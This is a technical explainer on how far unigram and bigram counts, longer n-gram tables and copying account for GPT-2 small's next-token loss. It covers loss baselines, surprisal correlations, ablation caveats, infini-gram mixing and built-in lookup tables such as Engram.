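# How much of GPT-2 small's next-token loss simple token statistics and copying explain

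## What GPT-2 small predicts and how a share of its loss is calculated

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four GPT-2 language models, and OpenAI released it in 2019. Given a passage of text, it outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. It is weak by present standards, but its weights are public and it runs on a laptop, so it has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network produces its outputs by examining its parameters and internal values.

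Two simple mechanisms might explain a good part of GPT-2 small's success at prediction. The first is counting which words follow which. "Obama" often comes after "Barack", so a table of these counts is enough to predict it. The second is copying from earlier in the text. If an unfamiliar first name and surname have already appeared together, the same surname is likely to follow the next time the first name appears. Measuring how much these mechanisms explain requires a unit for prediction success, and researchers have measured the share explained in at least four ways that can't be converted into one another.

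### Tokens, probabilities and loss

GPT-2 small works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced the GPT-2 family in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They built its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merges frequent sequences into new entries. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in several pieces. They blocked most merges between letters and punctuation because "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" had each been taking up a separate entry. The finished vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

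At every position in a text the model outputs 50,257 probabilities that add up to one. To score it, take the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and take minus the natural logarithm. This is the surprisal of that token:

$$s_i = -\ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A probability of 1 gives a surprisal of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average surprisal over all $N$ tokens that the model has to predict:

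$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

A lower loss $L$ means better predictions. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$, so a loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20. A predictor with no information gives each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability, so its loss is ln 50,257, or 10.82 nats, on any text.

Counts can do much better than that. An n-gram model, as Chang and Bergen define it in *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), predicts the next token from only the previous n−1 tokens. A unigram model therefore uses only the overall frequency of each token, a bigram model uses the current token, and a trigram model uses the current token and the one before it. The probabilities come from counting in a large body of text. Both an n-gram model and a neural network output a probability for the next token, so the same formula scores both. *Tracking Naturalistic Linguistic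 Predictions with Deep Neural Language Models* (2019), an early example of using both, calculates the surprisal of each word once with GPT-2 and once with a trigram model.

### From a token to a prediction

For each position in the text, GPT-2 small passes a vector of 768 numbers through its 12 layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

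Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. The model starts the stream by looking up a token's embedding and adding a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. There are 1,024 position vectors, so the model's context length, the most tokens it can take in at once, is 1,024.

Each layer then does two things in turn, starting with its attention heads. A head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It compares the current position's vector with the vector at every position up to and including the current one, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average a transformed version of those vectors, and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that separate parameters govern where a head takes information from and what it carries over. GPT-2 small has 12 heads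 in each layer, as Giles Thomas notes in his blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*. That makes 144 heads in all, each with 64 dimensions.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after the heads and transforms each position's vector without input from the other positions. It expands the vector's 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to 768 numbers. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, comes before the heads and before the MLP in every layer, and once more after the last layer.

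To get a prediction, the model compares the final vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This gives 50,257 scores, and the softmax function exponentiates them and divides by their sum, so that they become probabilities. In the notation of *Micro-Act* (2025), which uses GPT-2 to calculate perplexities, the last step is

$$P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(h_{i-1}W_e)_{w_i}$$

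where $h_{i-1}$ is the final vector at the last known token and $W_e$ is the embedding matrix. The matrix that turns tokens into vectors at the start is thus the same one that turns vectors into token scores at the end. It is also large. The released model has 124,439,808 parameters (Radford and colleagues gave 117 million, a miscount), and the embedding matrix holds 38.6 million of them. The 12 layers hold about 85 million, roughly two thirds of that in the MLP layers.

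In GPT-2 small, only attention heads move information between positions. A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so in principle the MLP layers could produce it alone. Copying from earlier text requires attention heads, and the ones that do it are called induction heads. When a token appears again, they raise the probability of the token that followed it the first time.

The second consequence is that GPT-2 small cannot hold a proper bigram table in its embeddings and has to build one somewhere in its layers. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which computes its output scores directly from the embedding of the current token. The best such a model can do is approximate a bigram table. Every larger transformer contains the same direct path from input to output, and they suggest that it often represents particular pairs, like "Barack" and "Obama", that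 no general rule of grammar covers. In GPT-2 small, however, the direct path uses the same matrix at both ends. Leaving aside layer normalisation and the position vector, its score for "Obama" after "Barack" is the dot product of the two embeddings, and so is its score for "Barack" after "Obama". The two scores are therefore equal, whereas real bigram statistics are far from symmetric.

### GPT-2 small's loss on different texts

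OpenAI trained the GPT-2 models on WebText, about 8 million web pages (40 GB of text) that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, excluding Wikipedia. OpenAI never released WebText, so outsiders measure the loss on other text. The nearest substitute is OpenWebText, an open attempt to rebuild it. The released GPT-2 small weights have a loss of 3.12 nats per token on the OpenWebText validation set, according to *nanoGPT*, Andrej Karpathy's code for training small GPT models. This loss means that the model assigns the correct next token a probability of about 4.4% on average (geometric mean).

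On FineWeb, a more recent and less selective scrape of the web, the loss is 3.50. This figure comes from another of Thomas's posts, *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, and covers 19.7 million tokens in sequences of 1,024. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large mixed dataset of the same name, has the broadest survey, listing GPT-2 small's perplexity on 22 separate collections. The evaluation treated each document separately, in segments of up to 1,024 tokens. The losses below are the logarithms of those perplexities.

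| Text | Perplexity per token | Loss (nats per token) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics (generated exercises) | 9.9 | 2.29 | 2.69 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 10.3 | 2.33 | 1.08 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 23.5 | 3.16 | 1.11 |
| Pile-CC (general web pages) | 26.5 | 3.28 | 1.09 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 27.0 | 3.30 | 1.13 |
| EuroParl (European Parliament, many languages) | 63.9 | 4.16 | 2.32 |

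Losses per token are comparable only when they are measured on the same text with the same tokeniser. The bits-per-byte column, calculated from a tenth of the test data, shows why. It divides the loss by the amount of raw text instead of the number of tokens. The mathematics exercises have the lowest loss in the table per token but the highest per byte. Their digits and symbols break up into tokens that average little more than one byte each, while a token of ordinary web text covers about four. Each short token is fairly easy to predict, but there are so many of them that the loss per byte is high.

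The loss also depends on how closely the text resembles the training data. GPT-2 small saw little text in languages other than English, and EuroParl contains a lot of it. OpenWebText also differs slightly from WebText, GPT-2's training set. When Karpathy trained the released weights a little further on OpenWebText, the loss fell from 3.12 to about 2.85, which he attributes to the mismatch between the two datasets. Thomas used a chart in the GPT-2 paper to estimate a loss of about 2.80 on WebText, which is roughly consistent with Karpathy's result.

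GPT-2 small's loss also depends on how much earlier text is available. The model has only a few tokens of context near the start of a segment and about a thousand near the end of a full one, so later tokens should be easier for it on average. A bigram table gains nothing from a longer context. Short windows should therefore reduce GPT-2 small's advantage over the table, which would make counting look more important than it does in long windows. With a window of a single token, the model would have exactly the information that a bigram table has. Chang and Bergen, whose work supplies much of the evidence on bigrams in GPT-2 small, trained and tested on sequences of 128 tokens.

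In OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 37.5 for the smallest model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the total log-probability by the number of words, not tokens, so the logarithm of 37.5 gives a loss of 3.62 nats per word, which is easy to mistake for a loss per token.

### The share of loss explained

With everything on one scale, the share of loss that a mechanism explains is

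$$\text{share} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{mechanism}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

A mechanism's share is how far its loss, when used on its own, falls below a baseline predictor's loss, divided by how far the whole model's loss falls below that same baseline. A mechanism with the same loss as the baseline scores 0%, and one with the same loss as the model scores 100%. All three losses have to be measured on the same text.

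The share of loss explained depends heavily on the baseline. The losses in the example below are invented, except the 10.82 nats for uniform guessing.

| Predictor | Loss (nats) | Share, measured from uniform guessing | Share, measured from unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 10.82 | 0% | −77% |
| Unigram | 7.5 | 44% | 0% |
| Bigram | 5.5 | 70% | 47% |
| Whole model | 3.2 | 100% | 100% |

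The bigram table reduces loss by 10.82 − 5.5 = 5.32 nats relative to uniform guessing, which is 70% of the model's 7.62-nat reduction. Relative to the unigram baseline, it reduces loss by 2.0 nats out of the model's 4.3, or 47%. Both calculations are correct, so whether GPT-2 appears to be mostly bigrams depends on the baseline.

The unigram baseline is usually more informative than uniform guessing. In the example, 44 of the 70 percentage points come from some tokens being common and most being rare. A predictor can use these frequencies without looking at the preceding text, and nobody doubts that GPT-2 small has learned them. The open question is how much the current token adds, and how much the rest of the context adds beyond that. Measuring from uniform guessing makes these contributions harder to see because it includes the large, easy gain from token frequencies. Uniform guessing is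 still a convenient common reference point, since its loss of 10.82 is the same for every text and requires no counting. With either baseline, a percentage can be interpreted only if the baseline is stated.

Carelessness about which text the losses come from can also change the answer. With the same invented unigram and bigram losses and GPT-2 small's real loss on OpenWebText, 3.12, the bigram share measured from unigram is 46%. It rises to 50% with the model's FineWeb loss of 3.50, and to 60% with its EuroParl loss of 4.16. The share rises because the model's loss is higher on text that suits it less, which narrows the gap between the unigram loss and the model's loss. A better model has a lower loss and so a wider gap, and a fixed count table will explain a smaller share of it.

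The word "explained" can also mislead, because the formula compares only average losses. Suppose a text has only two tokens to predict. A count table has surprisals of 1 and 5 nats on them, and the model has surprisals of 5 and 1. Both average 3 nats, so the table "explains" 100% of the model's improvement over any baseline, although the two do well on opposite tokens. Real predictors never differ this much, but the share still measures only how much a kind of information reduces the loss. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information to make its predictions.

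Adding the shares of two mechanisms can count the same reduction in loss twice. For example, if "Barack Obama" has already appeared in a document, both a bigram table and a copying rule will give "Obama" a high probability the next time "Barack" appears.

### Four kinds of evidence

Of the four, only the loss that a mechanism reaches alone goes into the share formula. It can show how much of the model's reduction in loss a given kind of information is enough to produce, but not that the model uses that information in the same way as the mechanism, as the two-token example shows.

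Researchers often report a correlation of surprisals instead. They take the surprisal of every token from the model and from the count table, then correlate the two lists. The result measures how far the same tokens are easy or hard for both predictors, but not how many nats either one saves. Chang and Bergen found a correlation of 0.624 between GPT-2 small and bigram predictions on web text. Neither this number nor its square, 0.39, is a share of the loss. If every surprisal from the bigram table doubled, the table's loss would double and the correlation would still be 0.624. Chang and Bergen preferred correlations to cross-entropies because correlations are easier to interpret across models and take less computation once the bigram surprisals are stored. They add that cross-entropies gave similar patterns of results, which is a fair reason to trust their comparisons between models.

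Agreement on the top guess is the fraction of positions at which two predictors rank the same token first. It doesn't measure whether they are equally confident in that token or how they distribute the remaining probability. If one predictor gives "Obama" 90% and another gives it 10%, and both give every other token less, they agree on the top guess. But when "Obama" comes next, their surprisals are 0.11 and 2.30 nats.

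In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution and measures how much the loss rises. The researcher can set the contribution to zero, replace it with its average, or use its value from some other text, and the choice can change the result. Ablation can show that the rest of the model depends on a component, but not how much the component would reduce the loss by itself. Chang and Bergen describe this as the difference between necessity and sufficiency. A component that performs one step of a longer calculation may be necessary without being sufficient for anything. A component that duplicates work done elsewhere may be sufficient, but removing it raises the loss only slightly because other parts of the model still do that work.

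In each model, they found a small subset of parameters that reproduces bigram predictions when all the other trainable parameters outside the embeddings and layer normalisation are set to zero. When they removed that subset and kept the rest, the loss rose drastically and the generated text collapsed into repeats of a single frequent token. Removing a random subset of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. The subset clearly matters, but a rise in loss after ablation does not belong in the share formula, because later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training, and some of the rise comes from their malfunction. Using the invented figures again, suppose an ablation raises the model's loss from 3.2 nats to 9. The rise of 5.8 nats is larger than the model's entire saving of 4.3 nats over the unigram baseline, so dividing the first by the second would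 credit the component with 135% of what the whole model achieves.

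## The loss that n-gram counts reach on their own

The share formula requires losses measured on the same dataset with the same tokeniser, but published losses for n-gram tables on OpenWebText or FineWeb with GPT-2's tokeniser are hard to find. The nearest measurement, which uses a different dataset and tokeniser, suggests that a bigram table achieves roughly half of GPT-2 small's improvement over unigram frequencies. The evidence for tables of longer n-grams is only indirect. It covers how often their predictions are correct, how much they improve a model's predictions, and how much training they save.

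### From counts to probabilities

An n-gram table gets its probabilities by division. It takes the number of times a token follows the last n−1 tokens in a corpus, and divides by the number of times those n−1 tokens appear at all:

$$P_n(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1},\dots,w_{i-1}) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(w_{i-n+1}\dots w_{i-1}\,w_i)}{\mathrm{count}(w_{i-n+1}\dots w_{i-1})}$$

In the 13-token corpus "the cat sat on the mat . the cat ate the fish .", the token "the" appears four times, twice before "cat" and once each before "mat" and "fish". After "the", a bigram table therefore gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "fish" 0.25, or surprisals of 0.69 and 1.39 nats. "On the" appears once, before "mat", so after those two tokens a trigram table gives "mat" a probability of 1 and every other token 0. If a new text contains "on the fish", the surprisal of "fish" is infinite, and so is the average loss over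 the whole text.

Testing a table on the corpus that supplied its counts hides this problem. On those same 13 tokens, the unigram table has a loss of 1.93 nats, the bigram table 0.46 and the trigram table 0.13. The 4-gram table has a loss of zero because no sequence of three tokens occurs twice, so the table has memorised the corpus.

Real corpora are far larger, but so is the number of possible sequences. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion bigrams and 127 trillion trigrams. WebText is 40 GB, or about 10 billion tokens at about four bytes per token, so it can contain at most one in 12,700 of the possible trigrams. Most of the missing trigrams are nonsense, but many are ordinary English that happens not to appear in WebText.

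Smoothing removes the zeros by giving unseen sequences some probability. The crudest method adds one to every count. In the toy corpus, which has eight distinct tokens, "fish" after "on the" would get a probability of 1/9. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the method works very badly. Even though "mat" did follow "on the", it would get only 2/50,258, a surprisal of 10.13 nats, compared with 10.82 for uniform guessing.

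Shorter contexts are a better source of estimates for unseen sequences. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) explains backoff, which drops the earliest token of the context when the full sequence has a count of zero, and repeats this until the count is positive. "Fish" after "on the" then gets its bigram probability, 0.25. But "mat" keeps its trigram probability of 1 and "cat" gets 0.5, so the probabilities of all eight tokens add up to 2.44 instead of 1. Katz backoff fixes this by discounting the observed counts and distributing only the freed probability among the tokens not seen after that context.

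Another option is interpolation, which averages the trigram, bigram and unigram estimates. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, "mat" after "on the" gets a probability of 0.59 and "fish" 0.09. The surprisal of "mat" rises from zero to 0.53 nats, while that of "fish" falls from infinity to 2.40 nats. In practice, researchers choose the weights by testing on text outside the corpus.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) counts not only unbroken runs of tokens but also patterns that leave a token out or accept any token in its place. For "the tired dog", a rule that accepts any token in place of "tired" can pool the counts for "the brown dog", "the old dog" and so on, which gives it far more examples.

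### Unigram and bigram losses on the Pile

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) counted unigrams and bigrams across the Pile to test whether language models learn simple statistics before complex ones. They report the entropy of each count table, which is the loss it would have on text with exactly its own statistics, as 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams. If a token averages four bytes, those would be about 8.0 and 5.7 nats per token.

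GPT-2 small's loss on the Pile is about 1.1 bits per byte for web pages and Wikipedia but above 2 for mathematics exercises and multilingual text, so its loss on the whole dataset is probably somewhat higher than 1.1. If it is 1.1, bigram counts account for (2.89 − 2.04) / (2.89 − 1.1), or 47%, of the drop in loss from unigram counts to GPT-2 small. The share is 50% if the loss is 1.2 and 53% if it is 1.3. Measured from uniform guessing, again at four bytes per token, the share is between 66% and 72% for the same three losses.

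These percentages rest on mismatched ingredients, and some of the mismatches flatter the table:

- The entropies describe the corpus that supplied the counts, so the table never meets an unseen pair. For bigrams this matters little, because the Pile has hundreds of billions of tokens and only about 2.5 billion pairs are possible. For much longer sequences it would make the figure useless, as in the toy corpus.
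- The table has the Pile's own statistics, while GPT-2 small learned from WebText. GPT-Neo 125M is about the same size as GPT-2 small and uses the same tokeniser, but EleutherAI trained it on the Pile. From the perplexities that Liu and colleagues report, its loss there is about 17% lower than GPT-2 small's. Against a model like that, the bigram share falls to between 43% and 47%.
- Belrose and colleagues used the tokeniser of the Pythia models, which splits text differently from GPT-2's. A bigram table with longer tokens sees more text at a time, so the difference could move the result either way.

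The Pile is also an unusual mixture of prose, code and technical writing, and a table counted on web pages alone might have quite different losses. The evidence reasonably supports "about half" for bigrams, but the second digit of any of these percentages is not meaningful.

Other studies have built n-gram tables without measuring the loss they reach on their own. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, calculated 1-gram to 5-gram probabilities on OpenWebText, but for whole words, and used them for correlations. Their method, Stupid Backoff, multiplies the estimate by a fixed penalty each time it shortens the context. The results don't add up to one, so they are good enough for a correlation but don't give a proper cross-entropy. Nguyen measures how closely n-gram rules can match a model's predictions,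 not how well the rules predict text.

### Matching the longest context

A trigram table uses only the last two tokens, even where the corpus contains a much longer match. Liu and colleagues removed this limit with their ∞-gram model, which finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the corpus and predicts from the tokens that followed it there.

Suppose the text so far is "dog sat on the". "Dog" never occurs in the toy corpus, so the longest match is "sat on the", and the ∞-gram model gives "mat" a probability of 1. Ordinary backoff would go on to shorter contexts for every token that never followed this match. The ∞-gram model stops at the longest match, so it uses the same context for all tokens and the probabilities add up to one without discounting. However, "fish" still has a probability of zero.

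A table of all sequences of every length would be too large to store. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the 5-grams alone would take 28 TB. Liu and colleagues instead store the corpus and a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so they can be counted by finding the first and the last. The index takes 7 bytes per token, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase.

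They tested the model on documents from every part of the Pile's validation set, using 360 billion tokens of its training set as the corpus. They removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents, since the model could otherwise have copied the next token from another version of the same page. They counted a prediction as correct when the model gave the real next token a probability above 0.5, which slightly understates how often its top guess is right.

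The ∞-gram model predicted 47% of tokens correctly, and a 5-gram table from the same corpus predicted 29%. The median match was six tokens long, and more than 90% of positions had a match of at least four tokens, so the 5-gram table was usually discarding context it could have used. The ∞-gram model's accuracy was above 75% when the match was 15 tokens or longer. It was good at completing stock phrases, names and multi-token words such as "hippopotamus". It was poor at predicting the first token of a name, which depends on what the text is about and is hard to predict from the last few words.

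Liu and colleagues did not calculate a loss for the ∞-gram model alone, because it would be infinite even though the model is right about half the time. At more than half of the positions, only one token had ever followed the matched context, so the model gave that token a probability of 1. That token was correct 75% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model gave the real token a probability of zero, which happened for more than one token in eight over the whole test.

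### Mixing the table with GPT-2's predictions

Mixing the two sets of probabilities avoids the zeros:

$$P = \lambda P_{\infty} + (1-\lambda) P_{\text{neural}}$$

Suppose λ is 0.3. If the ∞-gram model gives the real token zero probability, the mixture's surprisal is higher than the neural model's by −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. If the neural model gives the real token 1% and the ∞-gram model gives it 100%, the surprisal falls from 4.61 nats to 1.18. A few large decreases can therefore outweigh many small increases. Liu and colleagues used one value of λ where the corpus contained only one continuation and another everywhere else, and chose both to minimise perplexity on the validation set.

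The table below gives their validation results. The last column is the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities. All five models use GPT-2's tokeniser.

| Model | Trained on the Pile | Perplexity alone | Perplexity when mixed | Loss saved (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | no | 22.82 | 13.71 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | no | 14.42 | 9.93 | 0.37 |
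| GPT-Neo 125M | yes | 13.50 | 10.76 | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | yes | 7.46 | 6.69 | 0.11 |
| GPT-J 6.7B | yes | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.08 |

Giving weight to the table lowered the loss by 0.52 nats on the test set, which was not used to choose λ. That is a large reduction for GPT-2 small. The table must hold information that the model lacks, because adding it would not have helped if the model had already learned everything useful in the counts.

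Much of that information is probably specific to the Pile. GPT-2 small was not trained on the Pile, while the table was built from it and contains the standard phrases of court opinions and biomedical abstracts. GPT-Neo 125M was trained on the same data as the table, and mixing reduced its loss by 0.23 nats, less than half the reduction for GPT-2 small. A difference in training data can't easily explain that remaining reduction, but limited capacity could. A model with about 125 million parameters can't hold every recurring phrase in 360 billion tokens, and the reduction shrinks as models grow.

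Liu and colleagues report that mixing in the n-gram table closed 42% of the gap between GPT-2 small's perplexity and a perfect perplexity of 1. Measured in nats, the loss fell by 16%. Both numbers measure what the table adds to GPT-2 small's predictions, not the share of the loss it explains. A table could match most of the model's predictions and add nothing, or match few of them and add a lot.

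The size of the corpus also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Khandelwal and colleagues that found no substantial improvement from mixing n-gram models with transformers. Liu and colleagues also warn that the mixture may be worse at generating text, because the ∞-gram model occasionally assigns very high probability to a completely irrelevant token, which takes the text off topic.

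### Lookup tables inside neural models

In 2026 several groups built n-gram tables into neural networks. The most thorough account is *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, which introduces a module called Engram. The paper argues that transformers have no way to look something up with little computation, so they use several early layers to recognise fixed phrases that a table could supply at once.

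At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens. A hash function converts each sequence into a row number in a fixed-size table. Different sequences can land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, since two sequences that collide under one will rarely collide under all of them. The rows contain vectors learned during training, not counts. A gate compares the retrieved vectors with the current residual stream and multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1 before they go into the stream. This lets the network ignore an entry that doesn't suit the context. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a study of how to compress such tables, reports that Engram's gates tend to open on fixed phrases and multi-token names.

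Engram's "2-gram" consists of two tokens that the model has already seen, so despite its name, it corresponds to a trigram table when used to predict the next token.

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many MLPs and each token passes through only a few of them.

| Model | Loss without Engram | Loss with Engram | Saved (nats) | Same total parameters |
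|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 12 layers | 1.808 | 1.768 | 0.040 | no, Engram adds 1.6 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.7248 | 1.7109 | 0.014 | yes |
| 27 billion | 1.634 | 1.622 | 0.012 | yes |

In the two comparisons with equal parameters, the Engram tables replaced some of the experts, and both models needed the same computation per token. The best mix gave the tables 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token. When their share reached around 60%, the advantage had disappeared, so lookups could replace only part of the network's computation. With a single Engram module, the 12-layer model did best when the module was at layer 2, after one round of attention had given the gate some context.

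Savings of 0.01 to 0.04 nats are much smaller than the half nat that mixing saved GPT-2 small, because these models are far larger and had already learned most local patterns. Loss also falls very slowly late in training, so a small saving can equal many steps of training. The 27-billion-parameter model with Engram reached the ordinary model's final loss after 46,000 steps instead of 50,000, or 8% sooner. DeepSeek has since used the design in a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes 196 billion parameters of Engram tables, which now cover sequences of up to four tokens.

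The modded-nanogpt speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs, provides a test at GPT-2 small's size. *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, BlinkDL's late-2024 offshoot of the project, reproduces the rules, which allow the model 124 million parameters per token and require a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb. The first entry was a GPT-2 small replication that took 45 minutes. Later entries have changed the architecture a good deal.

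In January 2026, the same month as the Engram paper, ClassicLarry (2026) added a "bigram hash embedding", a table of learned vectors for hashed pairs of tokens, in *New Record*. Training took 9% fewer steps (1,600 instead of 1,765) and 5.6 seconds less, and ClassicLarry credits the table with 5.1 of those seconds. The same update fixed a bug and changed the learning-rate schedule, so the table may not account for the whole reduction in steps.

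Two very different models thus reached the same loss with 8% or 9% fewer steps once they had a table for short sequences. This is a rough estimate of how much training a transformer needs to learn those patterns without a table, and it is not a large part of the total. The estimate is probably too low, since the tables start out empty and the network has to use some of its training to fill them. It also leaves out bigrams in the strict sense. Every transformer already looks up a vector for the current token, so these tables save training only on patterns of three tokens or more.

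## How closely GPT-2 small's predictions follow n-gram counts

The loss of an n-gram table shows how well counts alone predict text, but not how closely GPT-2 small's predictions resemble the table's. Direct comparisons show a moderate resemblance. Bigram surprisals account for 39% of the variance in GPT-2 small's surprisals. In replications of the model, word frequency, 5-gram counts and similarity of meaning together account for at least half of the variance in log-probabilities. None of these figures is a share of the loss. The resemblance is strongest early in training, when the models still predict badly.

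### Correlation with bigram surprisals

Chang and Bergen found a correlation of 0.624 between GPT-2 small's surprisals and bigram surprisals. This means that the best straight-line formula based on bigram surprisals accounts for 0.624², or 39%, of the variance in GPT-2 small's surprisals, which measures how widely they spread around their average. They made the same comparison for seven other models, using web text from the OSCAR collection. Four of the seven belong to Pythia, a family of research models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile, saving copies at many points during training.

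| Model | Correlation with bigram surprisals | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 39% |
| GPT-2 small replication | 0.680 | 46% |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 | 34% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 34% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 54% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 48% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 42% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 40% |

Larger models' predictions mostly resemble the bigram table less, although the resemblance does not fall between GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. The overall decline is consistent with larger models making better use of the text before the current token.

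The replication comes from Chang, Tu and Bergen's *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023). They trained five models with GPT-2 small's architecture on 5.1 billion tokens of OSCAR, each with different random initial parameters and data order. The replication's training text matches the test text, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on WebText. The replication also processed at most 128 tokens at a time, so it had less opportunity to learn from distant context. Either difference could explain why its correlation is higher than GPT-2 small's.

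For comparison, the surprisals of any two of the five copies correlated at more than 0.95 after the first 1,000 training steps. Random starting points and data order therefore have little effect on the final predictions. Most of the gap between 0.68 and 0.95 must come from what every copy learns and a bigram table lacks.

Part of the 0.624 correlation comes from overall token frequency rather than from pairs of tokens. Common tokens such as "the" tend to be easy for both predictors and rare tokens hard, so a unigram table would also correlate with GPT-2 small. The correlation alone can't separate the effect of the current token from that of overall frequency.

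### The resemblance peaks early in training

Chang and colleagues saved each of their models at 222 points during training and compared the models' surprisals with those from n-gram tables up to 5-grams. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. Similarity to the unigram table peaked around step 1,000, after 33 million of the 33 billion tokens in the full run. Similarity to bigrams peaked next, followed by trigrams, 4-grams and 5-grams.

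A model can match short-range counts closely and still write nonsense. At step 1,000, one copy continued "This is" with "a few of the first of the same of the world's", in which almost every pair of neighbouring words is plausible. The phrase "of the first" appeared in 86.5% of the models' completions at this step.

Other models go through the same stages. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) reports that Pythia 70M's surprisals reached a rank correlation of 0.95 with word frequency after 128 of 143,000 training steps. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) tested Pythia models on 55 passages from an eye-tracking study to find out why better language models are often worse at predicting how long people look at each word. The models predicted reading times best at about the point in training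 when their surprisals were most n-gram-like. After that, their surprisals became less correlated with both reading times and n-grams.

So a high correlation with n-grams does not indicate a good model, and it can be a sign of a barely trained one.

### Frequency, 5-grams and similarity of meaning

The largest study of this kind, by Michaelov and colleagues, covers 1,418 saved models. It also comes closest to GPT-2 small among the studies that don't use OpenAI's weights. It includes four replications with 117 million parameters (OpenAI's original count for GPT-2 small) that differ only in their random seeds. They come from a project called Mistral, unrelated to the company, which trained them on OpenWebText for 400,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or roughly 200 billion tokens.

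They fitted the following formula to each saved model:

$$\ln P_{\text{model}} \approx b_0 + b_1 \ln P_1 + b_2 \ln P_5 + b_3 s$$

Here $P_1$ is the word's overall frequency and $P_5$ is its probability after the preceding four words, estimated with Stupid Backoff. The last term, $s$, measures how similar the word's meaning is to its context by comparing the word's vector with the average vector of the words before it. These vectors come from fastText, an older and much simpler system. After "the chef sharpened her", "knife" should have a higher $s$ than "passport".

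The regression chooses the four weights that bring the formula as close as possible to the model's log-probabilities. R² measures the quality of the fit as the fraction of the variance in those log-probabilities that the formula captures. An R² of 1 would mean that the formula could calculate the model's log-probability for every word exactly from the three inputs.

R² rose to a peak between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, and then fell sharply. The abstract's claim that three simple heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance refers to this peak. The peak occurred when word frequency had the most influence, at the stage where a model does little more than reproduce how common each word is. The influence of frequency then fell while that of 5-gram probability rose, until both levelled off.

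Michaelov and colleagues plot the final R² for the fully trained 117M replications but don't give the number. They report that R² levelled off for models below about 500 million parameters and that it never fell below 0.5 after the earliest steps, even in the largest models. Since the fit declined most in the largest Pythia models, the final value for the 117M replications is probably somewhat above 0.5. That is far below 98%, but still high for a formula with three inputs.

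These results are fairly robust. R² was almost the same on 39,474 test words not used to fit the regression. It also hardly changed when the counts came from the Pile for models trained on OpenWebText, or from OpenWebText for models trained on the Pile.

The choice of test words matters more. Each one came from a single sentence in FineWeb, with no earlier sentences for context, and met several conditions:

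- It was the fifth word of the sentence or later.
- The sentence had no capital letters after its first word, which excludes nearly all names.
- The word was a single token in every model's vocabulary, which excludes many rare words.
- The sentence did not appear in any of the models' training data.

Isolated sentences contain very little to copy. GPT-2 small's long context should help most with tokens such as a name that appeared two paragraphs earlier or an unusual word that the author keeps using, and the test contains almost none of these. The 5-gram formula would probably fit less well on whole documents, so an R² of 0.5 on isolated sentences is weak evidence of how well counts describe GPT-2 small on ordinary text with a thousand tokens of context.

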